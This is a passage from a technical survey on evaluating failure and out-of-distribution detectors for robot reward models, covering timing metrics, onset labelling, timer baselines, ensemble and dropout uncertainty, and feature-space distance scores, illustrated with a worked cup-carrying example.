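where N_fail is the number of failed rollouts, tₙ is the step of the first flag in rollout n, and T_max is the length of the longest rollout of the task. The sum runs over correctly flagged failures only. A failure caught at step 0 earns full credit, and one caught at the last step earns none. For the cup example,

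TWA = ½ [ (0.60 + 0.33 + 0.24) / 4 + 0.83 ] ≈ 0.56

This is less impressive than it may look, because a detector that always fires at step 0 gets ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, and one that never fires gets ½(0 + 1) = 0.5. A detector that waits until the last step and then judges every rollout perfectly also gets 0.5, so scores should be measured from 0.5 rather than 0.

TWA measures time from the start of the rollout, so it also ignores when the failure happened. Rollout C scores 0.24 for a flag that came 25 steps after the failure began. A flag at step 85, ten steps before a drop at step 95, would score only 0.14, although it is the only one of the two flags that leaves a chance to prevent the failure.

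Lead time fixes this by counting back from failure onset. The average lead time in the example is close to zero, but it combines one warning well before onset with one very late alarm, and a missed failure has no natural lead time to include. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead report an early TPR, the share of all failures flagged at or before onset. In the example, the early TPR is 2/4, compared with an ordinary TPR of 3/4. They plot early TPR against FPR and compute the area under the curve up to an FPR of 40%, because they consider a higher rate of false alarms impractical.

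A detector that always fires has an average lead time of 65 steps in this example and an early TPR of 1, so both metrics have to be read alongside false alarms. A positive lead time may also be too short to use. If the robot takes ten steps per second, rollout B's four steps of lead time last 0.4 seconds, which might be enough for software to stop the arm but probably not for a person to take over.

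### When does a failure begin?

The accuracy of measured lead time depends on the accuracy of the onset label. Podolinsky and colleagues define onset as the earliest point at which the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake but the robot is stuck, they use the moment when a human operator would take over. If the robot behaves sensibly but too slowly, they use the end of the rollout. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, applies these rules to the video. It first finds an approximate time, then refines it to a frame using a slowed-down clip.

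This costs about one cent per failed rollout, but annotators who each pick an exact frame can still define the onset of failure differently. Suppose rollout C has no drop. The gripper reaches the cup at step 50 and then nudges it back and forth until time runs out. An annotator who would have stepped in at step 50 puts the onset there and records a lead time of −25. One who considers the robot merely slow puts the onset at the end, which makes the same flag about 25 steps early. This raises the early TPR from 2/4 to 3/4, although the detector has not changed.

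Under the second rule, no flag on a timeout can count as late. Mahato and Ren's fallback to the time limit has the same effect. Stalls are common enough for this to matter. Among failures of the VLA policy GR00T on a set of simulated household tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues labelled 30% as stuck or making no progress and 1% as too slow. Lead times for drops and stalls should therefore be reported separately.

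Labeling individual frames as failing or not raises the same difficulty. The table shows the label each part of rollout A gets under several schemes, with onset at step 60. Podolinsky and colleagues compare the first four, using a window before onset that we assume here is 10 steps.

| Scheme | Steps 0–49 | Steps 50–60 | Steps 61–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | failing | failing | left out |
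| Onset | normal | failing | left out |
| Post-onset | normal | failing | failing |
| Trajectory (used by SAFE) | failing | failing | failing |
| Rising risk | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 |

The rising-risk scheme, from *ReAP* (2026), sets the risk at step t of a failed rollout of T steps to t/(T − 1). It needs only the outcome of each rollout, not the time when the failure began. *ReAP* uses these values as training labels, but anyone computing a frame-level AUROC for failure must also choose how to label each step. Under the trajectory scheme, a detector is penalized for a low score at step 5 of a failed rollout, even though the robot may have done nothing wrong yet.

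Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues try to find how long a failure was still avoidable, rather than when it began. They save the complete state of the simulator and policy every 8 or 10 steps. From each saved state they restart the rollout several times, either letting the policy continue or first running a short script that pauses the arm, may open the gripper, and backs away. The recoverability horizon is the last state from which the estimated chance of success is at least one half, and any alarm after it is too late, even if it is accurate.

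All 262 failures in their data ended at the time limit, so the end times don't show when the failures began. Of 66 failures by one VLA policy in altered scenes, only 14 had any recoverable state if the policy continued, and 34 did if the script was also available. For the other 32, no alarm at a saved state could have met the standard with these two responses. The estimates are deliberately cautious, so the counts are probably somewhat low. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state, so failures on a physical robot still need onset labels.

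### How rollout length gives failure away

In most experiments, a successful rollout stops at the moment of success, while a failed one runs to the time limit, so a detector has more chances to fire during failures. A detector that fires at random, with an independent 1% probability at each step, would flag 63% of failures lasting 100 steps but only 39% of successes lasting 50, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.62.

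A timer can do much better. Suppose five of the six successes in the cup example finish between steps 55 and 64, the sixth takes 90 steps, and all four failures run to step 100. An alarm that goes off at step 65, using no other information, catches every failure and flags one success.

| | OOD detector | Timer at step 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Mean trigger time, miss = 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
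| TWA | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Failures flagged before onset | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows with published data that a timer can outscore a detector. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, a timer calibrated in the same way as the detector of Römer, Kobras and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.971, against 0.712 for the detector. The timer's TWA was lower than the detector's, at 0.525 against 0.554, because its alarms came late. But using TWA only partly solves the problem, since the best possible timer for this task would reach 0.570.

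The cause is the stopping rule. Li, Fan and colleagues collected 816 new rollouts from a fixed policy and scored the same timer under two stopping rules. Its balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every rollout ran for the full time, and 0.965 when successful rollouts stopped as soon as they succeeded.

They also give a formula for the most that a timer could achieve, which needs only the lengths of the rollouts. A timer set to step τ flags exactly those rollouts longer than τ. If F_S(τ) and F_F(τ) are the shares of successes and failures that last at most τ steps, its TPR is 1 − F_F(τ) and its TNR is F_S(τ). Its best balanced accuracy is therefore

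½ [ 1 + max_τ ( F_S(τ) − F_F(τ) ) ]

In the cup example, the maximum is at step 90, when every successful rollout has finished and no failed one has, so the ceiling is 1.00. The ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 released sets of rollouts.

Elapsed time is a legitimate signal. A robot can measure how long it has been working, and an alarm for unusually long attempts may be quite useful. But a detector that uses camera images or a reward model should provide information beyond elapsed time, and high balanced accuracy alone doesn't show that it does.

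One control is to pick a fixed step and compare only the rollouts still running then. A timer classifies all of them the same way, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. At a quarter of the time limit on the block-pushing task, the published detector scored 0.533. This control is weak at later steps because few successful rollouts are still running. In the cup example, only one is left by step 70. Li, Fan and colleagues report a figure only when at least five successes and five failures remain. Cutting all rollouts to the length of the shortest, as SAFE does, keeps every rollout but may discard most of the period in which failures develop.

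### Accuracy against trigger time

All these measures except AUROC and the FPR at 95% TPR depend on the chosen threshold. Lowering it brings earlier flags and more false alarms, so comparing two detectors at one threshold each may only reveal that one was set more cautiously. The alternative is to compute accuracy and mean trigger time at many thresholds. For the cup example, four of them might give:

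| Threshold | First flags in A, B, C, D | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy | Mean trigger time, miss = 1 | Flagged before onset | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5, 12, 20, 30 | 5 of 6 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 4 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 26, 45, 48, 86 | 3 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 3 of 4 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 40, 66, 75, never | 1 of 6 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 2 of 4 | 0.56 |
| 0.77 | 48, 72, never, never | 0 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 of 4 | 0.60 |

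On a plot of accuracy against trigger time, the settings that no other setting beats form a curve called the Pareto frontier. One setting beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The threshold of 0.77 is not on the frontier, because 0.60 is both more accurate and earlier. The other three thresholds trade accuracy against earliness, and which is best depends on how harmful a late alarm is compared with a false one.

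Selecting by TWA would have given 0.77. Catching rollout C at step 75 adds 0.03 to TWA, while one false alarm subtracts 0.08. The same catch adds 0.125 to balanced accuracy. Any single score that combines accuracy and earliness implies a trade-off like this, and few users would deliberately choose TWA's.

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık compare monitors by these curves in their evaluation of Reward-DAgger. For each of several limits on the false positive rate, they try 3,600 settings and pick the one that fires earliest while staying within the limit. They choose settings on four fifths of the rollouts and measure them on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. Without that separation, the best of thousands of settings would look good partly by luck. The settings for the detector of Römer, Kobras and colleagues had been chosen on the test rollouts, and when Li, Fan and colleagues applied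 a similar separation, the detector's TWA fell by 0.040 on average.

The curve shows where the advantage from long failures begins, but does not remove it. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık mark the average length of successful rollouts on each plot, and a timer starts to separate failures from successes at around that point. In the cup example, a timer set to step 51 flags all ten rollouts and has a balanced accuracy of 0.50, while the detector reaches 0.75 at the same average trigger time. By step 65 the timer is more accurate than the detector. Only the early part of the curve is evidence that the detector responds to anything other than elapsed time.

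## Uncertainty read from the reward model's own predictions

The most direct source for an OOD score is the reward model itself. If slightly different versions of the model predict very different rewards for the same state, or if a single model spreads its prediction over many values, the predicted reward may be less reliable. These signals don't require recordings of failures, and some add almost no computation at run time. However, not all of them measure unfamiliarity, and researchers have mostly used them to improve predictions or plans rather than testing them as OOD detectors.

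### Many reward functions can fit the same data

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, writes a reward function for those terrains and never considers lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain classifier returns a meaningless label, the reward function turns that label into an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive into the lava.

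Their remedy is to treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, rather than as the definition of it. A path ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and a reward function is a list of weights on those features. If Alice's true preferences are w, the probability that she writes down the weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · E[wᵀφ(ξ)])

where the average E is over the paths the robot would take in the training environment if it followed w̃, and β is larger for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over w. No training path crosses lava, so the lava feature is always zero and the lava weight has no effect on the formula. All lava weights explain Alice's choice equally well, and the distribution over that weight stays as wide as it was at the start.

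The robot then draws sample weights from this distribution and picks the path with the best worst-case reward. Maximising the average reward would discard the uncertainty, because averaging the samples gives a single reward function. In small simulated grid worlds, the worst-case rule made the robot avoid lava, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers per cell. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted the cells into grass, dirt or target. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target, and uncertainty about the reward is of little use once an earlier step has made something new look familiar.

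The rule also steers the robot away from harmless novelty, such as an unexpected pot of gold. These reward functions are also linear, which is a more practical limit. Nobody can compute the full distribution over the weights of a large neural network, so builders use approximations that take less computation.

### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, one trains M copies of the reward model, each from different random initial weights and often on a different random resample of the data. At run time every copy scores the same state, and the OOD score is the standard deviation of their outputs:

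r̄ = (1/M) Σ rₘ,  s = √[ (1/M) Σ (rₘ − r̄)² ]

Suppose five ensemble members predict progress of 0.70, 0.72, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69 as the arm carries a cup. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.014. A little later they predict 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8. The mean falls only to 0.60, but the standard deviation rises to 0.26, so a threshold of 0.1 on the standard deviation would flag the second state and not the first. With five members, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. If the outputs were random draws from a bell curve, it would typically be off by about a third.

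The members' outputs also need a common scale. Progress models trained on targets from 0 to 1 have one, but models trained only on comparisons may not. If one member scores three frames 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and another scores them 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9, they agree on every ranking and every difference, but the standard deviation of their scores is 0.5 on every frame. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same problem because the worst case among several reward functions depends on where each function's zero is. The average features of behaviour in the training environment worked best among the reference points they tried. The analogous fix for an ensemble would be to subtract each member's average score over the training frames.

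The main drawback of an ensemble is computation, since M members need M training runs and M evaluations per step. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), the ensemble scores required training a second policy for 30,000 updates, whereas fitting an uncertainty head to the existing policy took well under a second. A common way to reduce the computation is to share one large network and train only several small output heads, but this makes the members more alike.

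### Dropout sampling

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout sampling keeps dropout active at run time, evaluates the same state K times, and uses the standard deviation of the K outputs as the score. It needs only one trained model, but still K evaluations per step.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) compares the requirements of ensembles and dropout with those of SCOD. Unlike the other two, SCOD needs no change to how the model is trained, but its evaluations take so much computation and memory that they slow planning.

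The weakness of dropout is that its spread need not have much to do with the training data. Take an output layer r = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where the xᵢ are the activations of the units feeding into it. If dropout removes each unit with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the output is

Var(r) = p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The amount of training data affects the dropout variance only through the fitted weights. With the weights fixed, raising the dropout rate p from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance for every state by nine. A familiar frame that activates many units strongly can have a higher variance than an unfamiliar frame that activates few. Deeper networks behave in more complicated ways, but the example shows why a high dropout variance alone is not evidence that a frame is unfamiliar.

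### Predicted variance

A single network can also have a second output, σ², that estimates the variance of the target around the first output, r. For a training target y, the usual loss is

L = ½ [ ln σ² + (y − r)²/σ² ]

This loss is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error over the inputs that the model does not distinguish. Suppose the camera cannot see the base of the cup, and half of the placements that look alike are stable (target 1) while the other half topple (target 0). The loss is then smallest at r = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25, which are the mean and variance of the targets. Predicting σ² adds one number per step to the model's output.

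For an unfamiliar state, training constrains the predicted variance σ² no more than it constrains the predicted reward r, so both can be wrong together. During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to r is (r − y)/σ², where y is the target reward, so examples with a large predicted variance have little influence on r. The model can reduce its loss on a difficult example by increasing σ² instead of improving r.

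*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) shows how predicted uncertainty can change during a task, though it uses a world model, which predicts what the robot will observe next, rather than a reward model. While a two-armed robot handled cables, the uncertainty tended to rise whenever a cable head was in view, and it rose rapidly when the robot tried to unplug the wrong cable. Once the dropped cable was completely out of the frame, the uncertainty returned to normal. The scene looked ordinary again, although the mistake had not been fixed. A monitor that checks only the current uncertainty and keeps no record of earlier alarms could miss such a failure.

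### A distribution over progress bins

Many progress models divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and return a probability pₖ for each bin centre zₖ. Three summaries are useful:

- mean: r̄ = Σ pₖzₖ
- entropy: H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ
- variance: V = Σ pₖ(zₖ − r̄)²

With ten bins centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, very different predictions can have the same mean.

| Where the probability lies | Mean | Entropy | Variance | Standard deviation |
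|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each of the two middle bins | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Half in each of the two end bins | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.2025 | 0.45 |
| Spread evenly over all ten | 0.50 | 3.32 bits | 0.0825 | 0.29 |

In the first prediction, the task is about half done. In the second, it has either barely begun or almost finished, as could happen if a cup has either fallen back to where it started or reached the shelf. The two predictions have the same entropy because entropy ignores how far apart the bins are, but the second has 81 times the variance.

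The first prediction may not reflect any uncertainty. These models are commonly trained on targets that split the probability between the two nearest bins, with more going to the closer one. A target of exactly 0.50 puts half in each middle bin, so even a perfectly certain and correct model would produce 1 bit of entropy. For a target of 0.45, which is a bin centre, the entropy would be zero. Whether a prediction exceeds an entropy threshold would therefore depend partly on where progress falls between bin centres. Finer bins reduce this effect on the variance, but not on the entropy.

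The distribution comes from a single evaluation, so it takes about as little compute as a predicted variance. It also has the same weakness, because nothing in the training makes the probabilities spread out for an unfamiliar state. The model may put nearly all the probability in one wrong bin.

### Which estimates reflect missing data?

Predicted variances and bin distributions learn from the spread of the training targets, so they mainly capture aleatoric uncertainty. Ensembles look for epistemic uncertainty by comparing different models that fit the same data, and dropout sampling attempts something similar by perturbing one model. An ensemble whose members each return a distribution can separate the two kinds:

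total variance = (1/M) Σ Vₘ + (1/M) Σ (rₘ − r̄)²

Here Vₘ is the variance within member m's distribution and rₘ is its mean. The first term is the members' average variance, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement between their means, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

If the base of the cup is hidden, all five members might return the end-bin distribution above. The first term is then 0.2025 and the second is 0. If the cup is an unfamiliar glass, each member might put all its probability on a different value, such as 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.068. Only the second case should be flagged as OOD. An alarm on the total variance would flag the hidden base before the glass, because the hidden base has about three times the total variance.

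### Why members can agree and be wrong

Disagreement detects only some errors, as a simple identity shows. If the true progress is y, the average squared error of the members is

(1/M) Σ (rₘ − y)² = (r̄ − y)² + s²

The ensemble reveals s² but not the first term, which is the error that the members have in common.

Ensemble members can make the same error because they share training data. Five members trained on successful videos may all treat an open gripper backing away from the shelf as a sign of progress. If the policy has released the cup too early, they may all predict progress between 0.94 and 0.96. If true progress is 0.3, they are wrong by about 0.65, but their standard deviation is at most 0.01. Resampling the data for each member does not help, because every successful video contains the misleading cue.

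The lava example reveals a second source. Suppose one trains an ensemble of linear reward models by gradient descent on data in which the lava feature is always zero. The gradient for the lava weight is then zero, so each member keeps its initial lava weight. If all members start at zero, they all predict that lava is harmless. If they start at random values, their predictions differ, but by an amount that depends on the initialisation rather than on anything about lava. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights towards zero during training, would gradually remove even this disagreement. In *Inverse Reward Design* the distribution over the lava weight stays wide because it includes every weight consistent with the evidence, whereas an ensemble contains only the few solutions that its training reached.

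Even the full distribution can produce confident but wrong predictions if it contains no good reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. No linear function of these values is likely to represent Alice's preferences well, so none of the sampled reward functions would be close to the right one.

Ensemble members with different architectures, pretraining and data should share fewer errors, but this isn't guaranteed. Robometer and RoboReward-8B came from different projects, yet both rewarded opening the wrong drawer in Luo and colleagues' experiment. An ensemble of the two might well have shown no unusual disagreement there.

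### An ensemble that rejected impossible plans

*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia et al., 2023) explicitly uses an ensemble as an OOD detector. In its planner, a language model proposes a sequence of skills, such as picking up a hook and pulling a box closer with it. Each skill has its own Q-function, which predicts the reward that will follow from an action in a given state. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the Q-function estimates whether the proposed step will succeed.

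The language model sometimes proposed impossible steps, such as picking up the table. The Q-functions had not trained on such steps and gave some of them high values, so the planner would have selected them. Lin and colleagues therefore trained eight Q-functions per skill and rejected a step if the variance of their predictions reached a threshold.

To set the thresholds, they generated 100,000 impossible combinations of state and action for each skill. The variance was about ten times higher on these than on the training data, at every level of predicted success. They chose thresholds of 0.10 for picking and pulling, 0.12 for placing and 0.06 for pushing. These are high for predictions between 0 and 1. If seven members predict 0 and the eighth predicts 1, the variance is 0.109, enough to reject a pick or a pull but not a placement. The second cup state above, with a variance of 0.068, would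 exceed only the threshold for pushing.

The tenfold gap is evidence that the ensemble could detect impossible actions, but these are an extreme case, so the gap is only weak evidence that it could detect subtler changes, such as a new kind of cup. The gap also comes from the same data that set the thresholds, so it isn't an independent test. The planner solved 82% of tasks against 13% for earlier methods, but every method in the comparison used the same rejection rule, so the difference cannot be attributed to the detector. The Q-functions took object positions and sizes as input rather than images. The check ran before the robot moved, so Text2Motion provides no evidence about how early an ensemble would warn of a failure during a rollout.

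Agia describes the same detector and thresholds in his 2026 thesis and also considers a softer alternative for a related planner. The planner subtracts a multiple of the ensemble variance from a plan's predicted value instead of rejecting uncertain steps. This penalizes uncertain plans without a threshold, but it still requires choosing the multiplier. The penalty alone would not be enough to monitor a rollout already under way, which needs a rule for when to stop.

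### Novelty to the policy, risk from a Q-function

ThriftyDAgger calls a human when a state is either novel or risky. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure novelty with an ensemble of policies. Each policy trains on a different resample of the human demonstrations, and the novelty score is the variance of their proposed actions, averaged over the components of the action. This estimates whether the state is unfamiliar to the policy. Risk comes from a Q-function that estimates the probability of eventual success, discounted so that later success counts for less:

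Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

A novel state triggers a call whatever its risk, so the risk estimate matters only in states that are not novel. Hoque and colleagues chose this design because they considered the Q-function trustworthy only near its training data. The policy's novelty score is therefore also used to judge whether the Q-function is reliable. It is an imperfect test, because the Q-function also trains on the robot's own rollouts, which may include states that the policies have not been trained on.

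They tested the method on a simulated task in which the robot threads a ring over a cylinder, and also trained versions that each left out one signal.

| Signals used | Success without help | Success with help available | Calls per successful rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 |

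The trained policies in the last two rows were equally successful on their own, so their results with help can be compared. With help available, the novelty signal raised success to 90% and the risk signal only to 60%. This fits the concern that a Q-function can be too optimistic in unfamiliar states, but the evidence is weak because each row had only 20 trials and the risk-only version called for help much less often. The experiment measured whether the calls for help were useful, not whether they identified novel states, so it is not a strict test of the ensemble as an OOD detector. It also provides no evidence about ensembles of reward models.

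### Confidence from the gap between two scores

Reward models trained on comparisons offer another kind of confidence. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, train a small network on top of a frozen image model to score two camera views of a scene. It learns from pairs of states in simulated tasks where the true reward is known. The probability that state a is better than state b depends on the gap between their scores:

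P(a better than b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sₐ − s_b)/τ))

Here τ is a constant fitted on held-out data. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2τ gives 0.88. On new rollouts of the training tasks, these probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average. A more flexible correction reduced the average error to 0.1 points.

Krack and colleagues motivate this confidence measure with the example of occlusion, where a model that cannot see the relevant object should be less sure which state is better. But they did not test the measure on occluded scenes or as an OOD detector, and good calibration on familiar tasks may not extend to unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar object could push one score far from the other, and the formula would turn that arbitrary gap into high confidence.

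The probability also describes a pair of states rather than a single one, so a monitor would need to choose which states to compare, such as the current frame and one from two seconds earlier. This could work poorly when an object slips from the gripper. The model's ranking accuracy was above 80% for medium differences in reward but fell for the largest ones. Krack and colleagues explain that two states can look almost the same while their rewards differ greatly, and that the model cannot identify the exact frame in which the object slips.

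### Distributions used to improve the progress estimate

Recent progress models predict full distributions, but mainly to make a better single estimate. *WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast a task is advancing. It trains on successful demonstrations replayed at varying speeds and sometimes in reverse. For each frame in a 32-frame window, it predicts a distribution over 30 bins for how far the task has progressed since the window began. It keeps only the mean of each distribution and computes the speed from the differences between successive means. A speed near 1 is the normal pace, a speed near 0 is a stall, and a negative speed means that the robot is undoing its work.

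Yu and colleagues use this speed to filter training data for policies. On a T-shirt folding task with demonstrations of up to 90 seconds, a policy trained on all the data succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and one trained on the filtered data succeeded in 19 of 20. This is good evidence for the speed estimate but not for the uncertainty, which the method discards. Because the windows overlap, the method also produces several estimates for most frames, but it keeps only their average. The spread between those estimates could be tried as an OOD score with almost no extra computation, although it would miss errors that the model makes consistently across windows.

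REMORA makes more use of the distribution's shape. Wang, Niu and colleagues designed it for tasks in which different stages look alike (*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, 2026). It predicts probabilities over 201 progress values. If the distribution has peaks at 0.2 and 0.8, the mean may be 0.5, a stage the task is almost certainly not in. The median is not much better, since it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when the probability of the peak at 0.8 rises from 49% to 51%. REMORA instead chooses the peak closest to its previous estimate.

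Wang and colleagues compared this rule with the median, using the same trained model. On a bottle-scanning task, where 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes, the average error in progress was 0.033 with the rule and 0.060 with the median. On a parcel-handling task, where only one of 196 episodes contained a mistake, the median was slightly better. The two-peaked predictions therefore seem to matter most when something goes wrong. But all these episodes ended in success, and the model had trained on annotated mistakes from the same tasks, so the comparison did not test OOD detection either.

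The peak rule could delay an alarm. Suppose progress was 0.8 and the cup may just have fallen, so the model now predicts one peak at 0.8 and a taller one at 0.3. The rule still returns 0.8 as long as the peak there remains among the candidates. For monitoring, keeping the whole distribution and treating a growing second peak at low progress as a warning would be better. *RARM* (2026) applies a confidence gate directly to the progress reward.

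A related experiment suggests caution about using entropy to detect failures. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues computed the entropy of a VLA policy's output tokens and compared it with other failure detectors on videos of a Franka arm. Entropy raised no false alarms on successes but caught very few failures, though a lower threshold might have caught more. The experiment also measured the uncertainty of the policy rather than the reward model, and its labels marked failures, not novel inputs.

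## Distance from the training data in feature space

An ensemble detects an unfamiliar state only if its members happen to disagree about it. Distance scores avoid this dependence by ignoring the predicted reward and comparing the state's features with those of the training data. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run an encoder, the part of a network that turns an observation into an embedding, on every training state.
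2. Fit a description of where those embeddings lie.
3. During a rollout, encode each new state and score it by its distance from that description.

Distance scores don't require recorded failures. Their meaning depends on the encoder and the data used to compute them. A large distance from the reward model's training data, measured in the model's own features, is evidence that the state is unfamiliar to it. Researchers have mostly tested these scores on policies, so the evidence below applies to reward models only by analogy, except for one study of a simulated humanoid.

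| Score | Formula for a new embedding z | Fitting | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)] | Mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training embeddings | One matrix multiplication |
| Gaussian mixture | minₖ √[(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)] | A mean and covariance matrix for each of K clusters | K matrix multiplications |
| Nearest neighbour | minᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖ | None, but all training embeddings zᵢ stay in memory | A search through the stored embeddings |
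| Random network distillation | ‖f(z) − f₀(z)‖² | Training a network f to imitate a fixed random network f₀ | Two network evaluations |
| logpZO | ‖Z(z)‖² | Training a flow that turns embeddings into noise Z | Several network evaluations |
| Autoencoder | ‖z − ẑ‖² | Training a network that compresses z and rebuilds it as ẑ | One network evaluation |

### Measuring distance in standard deviations

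Suppose an embedding has two features that are uncorrelated over the training data, with means of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. But a value of 2 is one standard deviation for the first feature and four for the second, so the Mahalanobis distance is 1 for (2, 0) and 4 for (0, 2). Some papers report the squared distance, which ranks states in the same order.

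The covariance matrix also records which features usually change together. Suppose one feature tracks the height of the gripper and the other the height of the cup, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, because the gripper usually carries the cup. With both features at 1, the Mahalanobis distance is 1.03. With the gripper at 1 and the cup at −1, as when the gripper drops the cup, the distance is 4.47, although each value is common on its own.

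Estimating the covariance matrix Σ requires no training, but it does require a lot of data, because with 2,048 features the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. If there are fewer independent frames than features, the data have no spread in some directions and Σ has no inverse. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a long recording may contain far fewer independent frames than its length suggests. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every variance. However, with a constant of 10⁻⁶, a direction with no measured spread gets a standard deviation of 0.001, so a harmless deviation of 0.1 in that direction produces a distance of 100.

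### Several good ways to do a task

A single mean describes the data badly if the demonstrations use different strategies. Suppose half of them approach a cup from the left and half from the right, so that one feature forms clusters at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single Gaussian fitted to both clusters has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 3. A state at 0 gets a distance of 0, the lowest possible, even though no demonstration reached it. A Gaussian mixture fits each cluster separately, and the same state is then 6 standard deviations from the nearest one.

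Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, fit such a mixture for a humanoid robot that restocks bags of chips. They were concerned about the opposite error, that a single Gaussian would flag legitimate alternative strategies. They used the score to study why a second round of retraining on the robot's own rollouts cut its success rate from 42% to 22%. They did not measure how accurately the score detects unfamiliar states or failures.

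Nearest-neighbour scores require no assumption about the shape of the data, but memory and search time grow with the training set. An hour of video at 25 frames per second, with 2,048 features per frame, takes up about 0.7 GB. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* tests PCA-kmeans, a related method that needs less memory and search time. It projects the embeddings onto the directions in which the training data vary most, summarises them by 64 cluster centres, and scores a new embedding by its distance to the nearest centre. The projection can discard the most useful evidence. In the two-feature example, keeping only one direction would drop the second feature, so (0, 2) would be indistinguishable from the mean.

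### Scores from trained networks

Random network distillation (RND) scores an input by the difference between two networks' outputs. One network, f₀, has fixed random weights, and the other, f, is trained to reproduce f₀'s outputs on the training data. The difference tends to be larger far from that data, where f has not been trained to match f₀, although f may happen to match it on some unfamiliar states too. The version in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* takes the policy's proposed actions as input along with the observations, so a high score may reflect an unusual action in an ordinary scene.

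The same paper introduced logpZO, which uses a flow, a network that gradually moves points from one distribution to another. This flow learns to move embeddings from successful demonstrations to standard Gaussian noise, in which every feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At run time, it moves a new embedding to a vector Z, and the score is the squared length of Z. A familiar embedding should end up at a typical noise vector, and an unfamiliar one should end up farther from zero. In the two-feature example, an ideal flow would divide the first feature by 2 and the second by 0.5, giving scores of 1 and 16, the squares of the Mahalanobis distances. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, a flow can adapt to data with a curved or irregular shape.

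The squared length is not quite a measure of density, because a flow also stretches and squeezes the space between points. The exact log density has an extra term for this:

log p(z) = −½‖Z‖² + ∫ div v dt + constant

Here v is the flow's velocity and the integral runs along the path from z to Z. A related method, lopO, includes the integral, which is hard to estimate when there are many features. Without the integral, however, the score can miss out-of-distribution states. For example, with clusters at −3 and 3, an ideal one-dimensional flow keeps points in order, so it moves the empty midpoint to the middle of the noise distribution. The state at that midpoint gets a score of 0, even though no demonstration reached it.

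On an A6000 graphics card, logpZO took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step. This is slower than a matrix multiplication but much faster than the 1.45 seconds needed by a method that samples 256 action sequences from the policy.

An autoencoder passes the embedding through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. The layer is too small to preserve everything, so training favours patterns common in the training data. In the two-feature example, the best linear autoencoder with a one-unit layer keeps the first feature and drops the second. Its squared error is 4 for (0, 2) but 0 for both (2, 0) and (200, 0), even though (200, 0) is a hundred standard deviations from the mean. A high reconstruction error is therefore good evidence that a state is unfamiliar, but a low one is weaker evidence that it is familiar.

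### A fallen robot that the reward model took for upright

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied an autoencoder to a reward model in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*. They wanted to teach a simulated humanoid to make arm movements, such as raising its left arm, from a single ten-frame video. Their reward, ORCA, estimates the probability that the robot has matched all the frames of the video in the right order, so it must measure how similar the current camera image is to each frame.

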